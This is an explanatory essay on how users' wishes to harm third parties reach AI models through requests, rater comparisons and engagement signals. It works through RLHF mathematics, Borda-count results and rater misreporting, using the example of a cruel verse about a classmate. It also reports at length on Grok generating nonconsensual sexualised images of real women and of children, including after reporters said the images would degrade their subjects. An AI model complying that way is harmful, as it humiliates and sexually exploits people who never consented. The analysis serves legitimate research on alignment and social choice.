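# Users' wishes for harm to other people: how AI systems learn them and what weight they should get

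## What is a wish for harm to a third party, and how do AI systems learn what people want?

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT on evidence of what people want, which comes from users' requests, the answers that paid judges prefer, and signs that people enjoy using the product. Most of the wishes in this evidence are harmless, but some are wishes that another person should suffer or look ridiculous. How these wishes get into a model and affect it is partly a technical question and partly an ethical one. Philosophers and economists have long argued over whether a bully's pleasure should count when a society adds up what its members want, and developers do the same kind of adding when they merge many people's preferences into one system.

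For example, a pupil asks an assistant for a funny verse about a classmate, Daniel, to read out on the last day of term. The request gives Daniel's full name and asks for plenty of jokes about his accent. If the assistant writes the verse and the pupil reads it out, it will humiliate Daniel.

The pupil is the user. Daniel is a third party, meaning someone who is affected by an AI output but neither asked for it nor judged it for training. Raters are the people who do judge outputs for training, and a company pays or invites them to compare or score a model's replies. The target of a wish for harm is the particular third party, or the group, that somebody wishes harm on, such as everyone who speaks as Daniel does. The pupil has also made a harmful request, which is one that would harm a third party if the assistant fulfilled it, whatever the user's motive.

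### Four motives, one verse

The motive can vary. One pupil might send the request because he likes the thought of Daniel blushing in front of thirty people. He has a malicious preference, meaning that another person's suffering or humiliation satisfies him in itself, not as a means to something else. The law professor Howard Chang retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen that isolates this kind of wish (Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*). In one case, a government moves some of a richer person's wealth to a poorer person. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one, which gives the torturer exactly as much satisfaction as the money would have. The victim loses the same amount in both cases. A theory that looks only at how satisfied each person is has to rank the two outcomes equally, which Sen counts against such theories.

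A different pupil wants Daniel to drop out of the election for class captain, or to pay back a debt. He wants the humiliation only as a means, and would not need the verse if he could get the same result without hurting anyone. That test is harder to apply to revenge. An avenger wants the suffering as a means if he would settle for an apology, but otherwise he is hard to tell from the bully.

Someone else just wants the class to laugh and hasn't thought about how Daniel will take it. This is indifference. Because there is no wish for harm, Daniel is not strictly a target, though he is certainly a victim.

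Another pupil has always found accents like Daniel's comical and would be astonished if Daniel took offence. Chang cites the legal scholar Paul Brest on this kind of prejudice, in which people can fail, without noticing, to give a minority the sympathy they automatically give their own group. Brest thinks decisions that reflect this are unfair in the same way as decisions that reflect open hostility.

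All four pupils can get the same verse if they enter the same prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's policy as the probability distribution over replies that it assigns to each prompt, so identical prompts get the same distribution. The prompt may include the earlier conversation, so a motive can change the output if the user types it in, but a user with a bad motive has good reason to leave it out.

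A request is harmful because of its consequences, whereas a preference is malicious because of the reasons behind it. An assistant can decline a harmful request without knowing why the user sent it, but anyone who proposes to give malicious preferences less weight than others has to find out the reasons, usually from data that do not contain them. Where the reasons are known, they can also affect what the right reply is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a good assistant might try to dissuade a user who wishes harm out of anger, and might refuse a direct request to harm someone.

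### Personal and external preferences

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a related distinction in a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books, between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some goods or opportunities, and external preferences, which are about who else should get them. His example was a law school that admits only whites. A white applicant may favour the rule because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one, or for both reasons. External preferences can also be kind, as when someone who never swims wants a pool for the sake of those who do.

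Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences does not match the distinction between malicious and non-malicious wishes. The bully's preference is external, but the would-be class captain has a personal preference that he pursues at Daniel's expense, and the pupil who wants a laugh is in much the same position. Dworkin himself thought the distinction could fail in cases of prejudice. A white student's wish for white classmates looks like a taste in company but often rests on contempt for black people as a group, and there may be no practical test that separates the two. Chang adds that Dworkin never specifies what counts as a "good". If the satisfaction of any wish counts, the bully can claim to want only his own enjoyment, which makes his preference personal. Chang supposes that Dworkin must have meant something narrower, perhaps only the holder's sensory or physical experiences,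 but this does not obviously help classify the wish for a laugh.

### How wishes reach a model

AI models learn people's preferences from the requests they type, raters' comparisons, and engagement signals, which are behaviours that developers treat as approval, such as clicks, likes, thumbs-up ratings or longer conversations.

A request conveys a wish directly. The pupil types a request, the assistant writes the verse, and the wish has taken effect with no further training. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and Keeling (2024) consider an assistant aligned with a user when it benefits the user on request and in the way the user expects. The verse meets that standard, but they do not think the standard is enough. The main complication they raise is that some users want to harm other people, and they want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal".

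AI systems learn from raters' comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers begin with a model that can already follow a user's questions. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, does not produce this ability by itself. For example, when Lambert gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated calendar entries. Next, developers collect comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two replies to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply people prefer. Finally, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language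 model towards replies that score higher.

In the September 2026 edition of the book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process in which developers also train on worked examples of instructions and on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert says the preference stage mostly supplies style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". Whether a joke about an accent is affectionate or cruel seems a fair example, since no program can check it the way it checks a sum.

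The reward model gives each reply a number, r. To connect these numbers with raters' choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability that a is chosen over b is one half. If a scores one point more than b, the probability is about 73%. Only the gap matters, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other replies. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. For each comparison the developer computes a loss, log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))), and adjusts the reward model to make the total loss as small as possible. The loss is about 0.31 when the winner is one point ahead and about 1.31 when it is one point behind.

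Suppose 100 raters see two answers to the pupil's request, the verse he asked for and a gentler one that leaves the accent alone, and 70 of them prefer the gentler verse. A reward model fitted only to this pair will score the gentler verse higher by the logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. In the last step of RLHF, the developer trains the language model for high reward, with a penalty for straying far from its starting point. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the starting model. If the starting model was equally likely to write either verse, at β = 1 it now chooses the gentler one 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. At β = 5 it does so nearly 99% of the time. If 70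 raters had preferred the cruel verse, the model would choose that verse at these same rates.

The 30 dissenters have little effect on the result. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreement as noise around a shared right answer. But in effect it counts votes, and under ideal conditions it ranks replies as a Borda count would, by how often people prefer each reply to the others, regardless of how strongly.

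A comparison also does not record why the rater chose as he did. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress, raters mostly answer narrow questions, such as how well a reply follows the instructions, and do not report what they want for their own lives. A rater may pick the crueller verse because it is funnier, because he dislikes the accent too, or because the pupil asked for cruelty and the guidelines reward doing as asked. All three reasons produce the same entry in the data. Some developers replace the raters with an AI system that follows written principles, but somebody still has to choose the principles and settle disagreements about them.

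Learning from engagement requires no raters. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, much research on recommender systems, the software that picks what to show a user next, assumes that the item a person is most likely to engage with is the one that person finds most rewarding. A common model of such choices makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected value to the chooser and β measures how reliably the chooser picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. A click can therefore be modelled in the same way as a rater's verdict, as evidence of a hidden score. If the pupil gives the verse a thumbs-up and asks for four more, a system that learns from such behaviour treats this as evidence that the verse was good. Gabriel and Keeling object that people click on things that neither benefit them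 nor reflect their values. Their objection concerns the person who clicks, and Daniel has a separate one.

### The person missing from the data

Daniel did not write the prompt, was not hired to compare the two verses, and was not there to press a thumbs-down. Targets are normally excluded in this way on all three routes. A better sample of raters would not by itself change this, because Halpern and colleagues say a reward model should generalise to the wider population of users. In the economic terms of *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Daniel's humiliation is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the system's operator. A system can serve its operator's goals perfectly and ignore every such cost. Gabriel and Keeling expect non-users to lose out most easily where the harm is spread thinly.

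Daniel's interests can affect training in several ways. A rater may happen to share his accent, and developers can seek out such raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour choosing raters whom a given harm affects most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. Developers can also write rules against humiliating named people. Otherwise, Daniel depends on strangers who rate the cruel verse lower out of sympathy for him.

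That sympathy is an external preference. Dworkin wanted to exclude all external preferences, even kind ones, because they count some people twice. The swimmer, for example, benefits from both his own wish for a pool and his admirer's. This argument assumes that everyone affected has already been counted once. But Daniel isn't counted at all in a set of raters' comparisons, so a filter that removed every external preference would remove both the bully's malice and the sympathy, which is the only thing in the data that favors Daniel. A filter that removed only malicious preferences would avoid this problem, if someone could build one.

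### Full, reduced or no weight

If developers could identify malicious preferences, they could multiply each one by a factor k before adding it to everything else. A k of 1 would give the preference full weight, 0 would give it none, and anything in between would discount it. The philosopher R. M. Hare accepted full weight in principle, but trusted that hatred would hardly ever outweigh its victims' suffering in real cases. Chang argues for zero, at least where the preferences of others would settle how a person is treated. The economist John Harsanyi also argues for zero for sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

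Chang rejects a mere discount because, at any weight above zero, the pleasure of a large enough crowd can still outweigh the victim's misery. Suppose Daniel's misery is twenty times as great as the pleasure any one classmate takes in it. At full weight, 21 amused classmates are enough to justify the verse. At k = 0.1 it takes 201, which is more people than the class has but far fewer than an online audience can have. The standard loss function has no k and gives every comparison a weight of one, whatever moved the rater. A developer who makes no decision about malicious preferences has therefore, in practice, given them full weight.

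## What do users ask for when they want someone else hurt?

How much that default matters depends partly on how often users ask for harm to other people, which is hard to know because most conversations with AI systems are private. An exception began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Both the requests and the pictures Grok posted were public, so for a few weeks journalists and researchers could count them.

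### Counting the Grok requests

Shortly before the surge, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owned X at the time, announced a feature that let users edit any picture on X with one click. On New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day strangers asked Grok to put her in a bikini, and soon nearly naked pictures of her were circulating. When she protested on X, other users asked Grok for more explicit ones.

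Her case comes from Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). The reporters also reviewed the public requests sent to Grok during ten minutes at midday, US Eastern time, on 2 January, and found 102 attempts to have people, mostly young women, edited into bikinis. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, so a count of finished pictures could have missed nearly three quarters of the attempts. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes of being posted. Ten minutes in the middle of a craze is too short a sample to estimate overall demand.

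*Grok'd*, a report by the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, analysed 1,625 requests from one hour on 7 January, 1,168 about pictures of women and 457 about pictures of men. Its analysts classed 98% of the requests about women as sexualised, against 66% of those about men. Requests about men more often aimed at ridicule, with users asking for them to be made fat or "gross", or dressed as terrorists. More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording. Because the analysts had to search by keyword, their sample is good evidence of what abusive requests contain, but it can't show what share of all requests are abusive.

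Most of the larger figures are counts of pictures. *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports an analysis by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. She found that Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" pictures an hour over 24 hours from 5 to 6 January, while the other five leading sites for such material averaged 79 an hour. Her hourly figure is sometimes repeated as a daily total, as in Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The Bloomberg story doesn't explain how she classified the pictures.

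The best-known estimate is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised pictures on X between 29 December and 8 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) extrapolates this figure from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures Grok produced there in that period. An AI classifier marked 12,995 of the sampled pictures, or 65%, as sexualised. The researchers also found 101 sexualised pictures that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. The sampling error on the 65% is only about one percentage point either way, but the 101 cases are compatible with a total of anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

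A bigger problem is that the three million pictures include any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear. The researchers did not look at the prompts, and they say they cannot tell how many of the people shown had consented, or how many of the original pictures were already sexualised. The count would include Musk's own picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used a narrower category, sexualised pictures of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million pictures Grok posted in nine days, or at least 1.8 million, were in this category. Grok had posted only 311,762 pictures of any kind in the nine days before.

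*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European research group AI Forensics, examined pictures and posts from 25 December to 1 January. Of 20,000 pictures made for about 8,500 users, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The report also examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, nearly always under somebody else's post, and an AI classifier judged "at least a quarter" of the 50,000 to be requests for images. The group's later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), overstates this finding by describing all 50,000 as image prompts.

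The number of requests for nonconsensual pictures of real people is unknown, though it was certainly very large. A single user could make many requests, and none of the counts gives the share of X's users who took part.

### "The same consequences"

On 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone making illegal content with Grok would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI's terms of service likewise make users responsible for what the system produces. AI Forensics objects that the company could have foreseen the abuse because simple prompts were enough to produce it. Users and the company can both be to blame. But if users are only punished afterwards, the system has already acted on their wish, and the target can't be sure that the punishment will come.

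A 23-year-old student, whom Bloomberg calls Maddie, posted a photograph of herself with her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the pictures, but she got no answer. When she reported a different post by one of the two strangers, X replied that it broke no rules.

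Around 9 January, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers, and in the middle of the month it said the account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of pictures showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. X had spoken of punishing users, but it could evidently cut the output sharply by changing the tool.

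The changes were less effective away from the public account. Nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters story, Grok produced them in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The reporters invented cover stories in which the person had not consented, and in 17 of the 45 successful attempts they had told Grok that the picture would be used to degrade the person. One reporter described a shy colleague, asked for a bikini picture to pass round the office, and then added that the man had been abused as a child and that his distress was what made it funny, and Grok made that picture too. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or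 nearly the same prompts every time.

Ofcom, the British media regulator, gives a more favourable account in its October 2026 update, which says that xAI restricted the standalone service in January, after Ofcom intervened, so that people could not generate or view real people in revealing attire. The Reuters tests suggest that any such restriction let many of these images through at first. It was probably still failing in June, when WIRED went through hundreds of public Grok links and found dozens of highly sexualised pictures and videos of famous women, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports. Users' creations are private by default, so this check could not measure how common such material was. The Canadian Center for Child Protection later identified 65 cases in which Grok had made sexualised or exploitative pictures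 of children before X stopped the account, according to The Indian Express' *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X*. Some of the children were victims already known to the police. By October Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law, and governments had begun to write new laws, including an EU ban on nudification tools. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that the ban took effect in December.

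### Ordinary chat logs

The Grok episode was a craze on a platform that made joining in easy, so it is a poor guide to what people ordinarily ask of assistants. Two large public collections of conversations are closer to that. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a million conversations from a website where anyone could try different models for free. OpenAI's moderation classifier, a program that labels text by type of harm, flagged about 5% of them. It flagged about 2% of all conversations for harassment and well under 1% for hate. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two classifiers over a similar collection, *WildChat*. More than 10% of users' messages were flagged as toxic by at least one classifier, and less than 4% by both.

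A gap that wide suggests that the share depends heavily on the classifier. Classifiers mostly detect abusive language, which is not what makes a request harmful. They can flag a novelist's villain, an insult aimed at the chatbot or a researcher testing the safeguards, but may miss the pupil who politely asks for a funny verse about Daniel's accent. These are also shares of messages or conversations, so a few persistent users can raise them, and users who know that their words will be published may hold back their worst requests.

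Developers see far more, but they publish little that would show how often users make such requests. The misuse reports of OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe particular accounts that the companies banned, chiefly for fraud, hacking and covert propaganda. They show what determined abusers do, but are unlikely to include a pupil who mocks one classmate. Nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing the total number of requests and how many were harmful, including those the companies missed.

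### How common is cruelty for its own sake?

Even a perfect count of harmful requests would include those made out of greed, thoughtlessness or lust as well as malice. Psychologists and economists have tried to observe malice more directly.

Psychologists usually measure sadism with questionnaires, which can rank people but can't show how many are sadists, because the scale has no natural cutoff. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) also tested behaviour. About 70 participants chose between killing insects in a grinder, helping with the killing, cleaning toilets and putting a hand in ice water. Roughly a quarter chose to kill, and they scored higher on sadism than the rest. (The grinder was rigged and no insect died.) In a second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with noise, and only those high in sadism would do a dull task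 first to be allowed to. Their willingness to work for the chance comes closer to showing a preference for another person's suffering, but the samples were small.

In an economics experiment by Zizzo and Oswald (2001), *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, participants could give up some of their own winnings to destroy someone else's, at a price of up to a quarter of the sum destroyed. Most of them destroyed something. Many may have been correcting an unfair advantage or protecting their own rank rather than acting from malice, since richer participants lost more and some of the richer ones had received an arbitrary bonus. Someone who destroys money to protect their rank would be just as happy to get ahead by earning more, so their preference is competitive rather than malicious on the definition used here.

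Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, removed most of that excuse. Two players each received a sum of money, and each could destroy part of the other's without gaining anything. When the victim could see who was to blame, players destroyed money in fewer than one in ten decisions. When chance might also destroy some of the money, so that the victim couldn't be sure who was to blame, the rate rose to almost 40%. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2011) made players pay a little to destroy money and let them do it only once. About a tenth did so when the victim would know, and about a quarter when chance could have been to blame.

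Participants may press a button that destroys someone else's money because they are bored or because they think the experimenter wants them to. Comparing open with hidden destruction partly addresses this doubt, because people who know the act is nasty have a reason to press more often when nobody can blame them, while bored or confused people have no particular reason to. But the comparison cannot show that participants enjoyed the other player's loss. Some may have wanted to be ahead, and others may have expected the other player to destroy their money and struck first. The sums were small and the victims were anonymous, which made the act easier but also meant that a bully could not see the victim's face.

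These experiments make it hard to believe that malicious preferences are extremely rare. But I would not apply a figure of 10% or 25% to chatbot users, because changing who could see the act more than doubled the rate in both games. Most chatbot users are anonymous, and anonymity tends to increase destruction.

### From the request to the motive

Some of the Grok prompts come close to revealing malice. Mikomi, a costume performer who has survived cancer, told Bloomberg that a user had asked Grok to make her "bald like if she had cancer". Indicator reports that a user had a swastika bikini added to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. Sexual desire doesn't explain such requests well, because their cruelty depends on knowing what the person has been through. But the users may have wanted their friends' approval, and might have dropped the idea if nobody had been watching.

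Most requests are much weaker evidence of malice. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users wish harm on somebody they know, and that 8% of them ask for a humiliating picture in a given month. Suppose also that 2% of the other 900 ask for one, as a joke or out of lust. That makes 8 malicious requests and 18 others. The malicious users are four times as likely to ask, yet they are fewer than a third of those who do. These numbers are invented, and with other numbers the malicious users could be the majority. The logs don't show how many users are malicious or how often each group asks, so the calculation can't be done for real users.

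Later requests are more informative than the first. The people who asked for more explicit pictures of Yukari after she had objected could not claim that they thought she wouldn't mind. This rules out innocent ignorance and makes thoughtlessness hard to believe, but lust, showing off and revenge remain possible motives. A developer who waits for this kind of evidence will get it only after the target has been harmed and has complained.

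## How do raters' wishes enter a reward model?

When a rater picks the cruel verse about Daniel, the training data doesn't record why, and it usually omits his identity and mood too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model as input.

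"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of an imaginary company that trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions. The company asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid scheme for students from poorer families. Most of its customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This saves richer students a little reading but deprives poorer ones of information they need in order to pay for college. The reward model can't tell the two groups apart because the data doesn't include income.

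Hidden context also includes a rater's carelessness, a standard that changes from day to day, and a dislike of Daniel's accent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds working conditions. If these affect a whole team of raters in the same way, the resulting distortions will not cancel out. The paper presents this as a plausible source of bias and proposes an audit to look for it, but does not claim to have measured the size of the effect.

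### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result mentioned earlier, that standard reward learning combines raters' choices by Borda count. If there are n candidate replies, the Borda score of reply a is

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ P(a preferred to b)

where the sum runs over all n replies b, and P is the share of comparisons that a wins against b. The sum includes a itself, which counts as a tie and contributes one half. The theorem is that the reward model scores one reply above another exactly when its Borda score is higher. It assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that is free to give each reply any score.

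Halpern and colleagues trace the main step of the proof to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Training adjusts each reply's score until no small change would reduce the loss. The reply's predicted win rate, averaged over all the replies it could face, then equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. Raising a reply's score always raises its predicted average, so training must give a higher score to a reply with a higher Borda score.

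Suppose 100 raters compare three replies to the pupil's request: the cruel verse he asked for, a mild tease, and a kind verse. Sixty somewhat like the cruel verse and forty hate it.

| | A: cruel verse | B: mild tease | C: kind verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of the 60 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to each of the 40 | −6 | 0 | 1 |
| Average value | −1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Borda score | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

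The cruel verse beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40, so its Borda score is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.57, the highest of the three. Yet it has the lowest average value, and the mild tease has the highest. The fitted rewards are about 0.27 for the cruel verse, 0 for the tease and −0.27 for the kind verse. The reward model therefore predicts that the cruel verse beats the tease 57% of the time and the kind verse 63% of the time. The true figure is 60% for both, which equals the average of the two predictions, as the proof requires.

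### Votes without intensity

Now suppose the developer hires Daniel as rater 101. He ranks the kind verse first and the cruel one last, and the cruel verse is worth −100 to him. The cruel verse's average value falls from −1.2 to about −2.2, but it still beats each of the others by 60 votes to 41. Its Borda score falls only from 0.567 to 0.563, and that score would be the same if the verse were worth −1,000 to him. The cruel verse would lose only if at least 21 people with Daniel's ranking joined the original hundred.

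More votes of the same kind would not solve this. Suppose the forty only mildly disliked the cruel verse, each valuing it at −1 instead of −6. They would vote exactly as before, but the cruel verse would now have the highest average value, 0.8. The votes would therefore be the same whether the cruel verse was the best reply on average or the worst. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

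Ignoring intensity also has an advantage, because a rater who would be overjoyed to see Daniel humiliated gets only one vote per comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Standard training gives a malicious preference full weight, but only as an ordinary vote. A utilitarian who gave it full weight would also count how strong it was and how miserable Daniel would be.

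The example assumes that each rater always picks the reply he values more. The Bradley–Terry formula, on which the reward model relies, instead assumes that raters sometimes pick the reply they value less, especially when the two are close in value. If the hundred raters chose by that formula, each of the sixty would pick the tease over the cruel verse about 27% of the time, while the forty would almost never pick the cruel verse. The tease would then win, with a Borda score of 0.54 against 0.49. The votes would therefore reflect how strongly raters feel, but only a little. A rater who values the cruel verse at 6 less than the tease already rejects it more than 99% of the time, so a loss of 100 would barely change his votes.

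Halpern and colleagues describe a more general result, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), that the more decisively raters choose, the more total satisfaction standard reward learning can lose in the worst case. Other recent work collects more information from each rater, such as a second comparison or the time taken to decide. This can show how strongly raters feel, but it provides no information about Daniel unless he is hired as a rater.

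### The choice of candidates

In the example above, the tease could not have won, because a reply that every rater ranks second of three always scores exactly one half. Suppose instead that the forty like the tease best, then the kind verse, then the cruel one. The tease then beats the kind verse by 100 votes to none and wins with a Borda score of 0.63, although sixty raters still prefer the cruel verse to it. Halpern and colleagues describe this as typical of the Borda count, which tends to favour broadly acceptable replies over ones that some people love and others hate.

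Many developers lose this benefit because they reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a majority verdict before training, which removes the forty dissenters' votes from the data. The reward model then ranks replies by how many pairwise comparisons they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. The cruel verse wins both of its comparisons by 60 to 40, so it ranks first again.

The result also depends on which replies the raters see. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model often produces many versions of the same answer, and that the Borda count is sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose the forty still like the tease best, but four of the six candidates are versions of the cruel verse that raters find equally good. The cruel verses now score 0.53 and the tease 0.52, though no rater has changed his mind. A developer could easily end up with such a set, because the candidates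 come from a model responding to the pupil's request for cruelty.

A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every reply to every prompt, so it can't give each reply whatever score fits best. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a trained reward model can give one of two replies a higher score even when every rater prefers the other. Their proof uses a simplified reward model that adds up fixed features of each reply, and it doesn't show how often this happens.

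### When a rater gains by lying

Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that voters can sometimes do better under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, a familiar weakness of the method. In the original example, the forty raters who hate the cruel verse vote honestly and get it anyway. If 21 of them pretended to prefer the tease to the kind verse, the tease would overtake the cruel verse. The tease is worth 0 to each of them, and the cruel verse −6.

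Raters who like cruelty can use the same trick. Suppose the forty honestly like the tease best, so the tease wins. If 21 of the sixty pretend to prefer the kind verse to the tease, the tease's score falls below the cruel verse's, and the cruel verse wins. These raters don't have to exaggerate how much they like the cruel verse, so a developer who checked only the votes on that verse would find nothing odd.

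*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two training methods that other researchers designed for raters with diverse preferences. With both methods, a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting his preferences, so neither is strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the proof, a rater who disagrees strongly with everyone else gains a large influence over the final model by overstating his preference about a feature that nobody, including him, cares about.

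"Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" proves that if raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences, a method with k raters can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the total satisfaction that the best possible model would provide. The proof uses a form of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either let one fixed voter decide or restrict the choice to two fixed options. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes taking the median of raters' estimated preferences, which reduces the influence of an extreme report, but this method's guarantees need further assumptions.

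Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a result more favourable to ordinary pooled training, but in a narrower setting. They assume that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, that the model chooses between two replies at a time, and that the training questions resemble those the model gets in use. Under these assumptions, a model trained on the pooled comparisons has, on average, the same effect on people's welfare as one that answers each question by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice. If raters always choose what they prefer, none can gain by lying.

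In the classmate example, the lies about the tease and the kind verse worked because they changed the position of a third reply. When the model only ever chooses between two replies, lying about a pair makes it more likely to pick the one the liar likes less, and gains him nothing elsewhere.

Even so, copying a random rater can be bad for people with strong preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss in total satisfaction has no limit when a large majority with a weak preference outvotes a few people with a strong one. When they tested several rules on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared replies from language models, pooled training left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

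The random draw also shows whose wishes count. A rater's weight is his share of the comparisons, so a developer sets the weights, knowingly or not, by choosing whom to hire. Daniel has no chance of being drawn. To manipulate the result, someone must be in the pool, have a good idea of how others will vote, and care how the model later behaves. Most paid raters probably don't meet all these conditions, but an organised group might.

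### From 60 per cent to nearly always

In the last step of RLHF, the factor β sets how strongly training pushes the language model towards replies with high rewards. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show what this does to disagreement between raters. When there are only two replies, the new probability of each is proportional to its old probability multiplied by its share of the votes raised to the power β. (They define β the other way up, so their β is one divided by the one used here.)

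Suppose only the cruel verse and the tease are available, 60% of raters prefer the cruel verse, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. At β = 1 the model matches the raters' split, as before. At β = 10 the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, which gives about 58 to 1, so the model writes the cruel verse 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose values equivalent to a β between 10 and 100. In their example, the model at β = 10 produces the reply preferred by an 80% majority 99.9999% of the time. If all three verses from the table were available, the model at β = 10 would write the cruel verse 93% of the time, the tease 6% and the kind verse less than 1%.

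The model's behaviour is most sensitive to raters' preferences when they are almost evenly split. At β = 10, raising the share who prefer the cruel verse from 45% to 55% raises its probability from 12% to 88%. A few raters can therefore change the model's behaviour far more than their number suggests. Slocum and colleagues accept that some sharpening is useful, because when raters disagree only by mistake, following the majority filters out the errors. But the votes don't show which disagreements are mistakes.

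Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, coined the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They attribute it to the starting model, whose biases survive training even when the reward model represents raters' preferences perfectly. These biases can also outweigh a majority preference. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the tease, but the starting model writes the cruel verse 99 times in 100 when asked for cruelty. At β = 1 the trained model still writes the cruel verse more than 98% of the time, and at β = 10 it does so about 63% of the time. Raising β reduces the starting model's influence but exaggerates the raters' majority.

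These figures describe where ideal training would end up. Developers often stop earlier, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the bias without removing it. In their experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model usually gave one of two random replies nearly all the probability, possibly because replies of different lengths have very different probabilities. The imbalance between two particular texts may therefore be weak evidence of whether a model tends to be cruel. Slocum and colleagues observed a loss of variety more directly. When they trained a small model on preference data and asked it for a hundred two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

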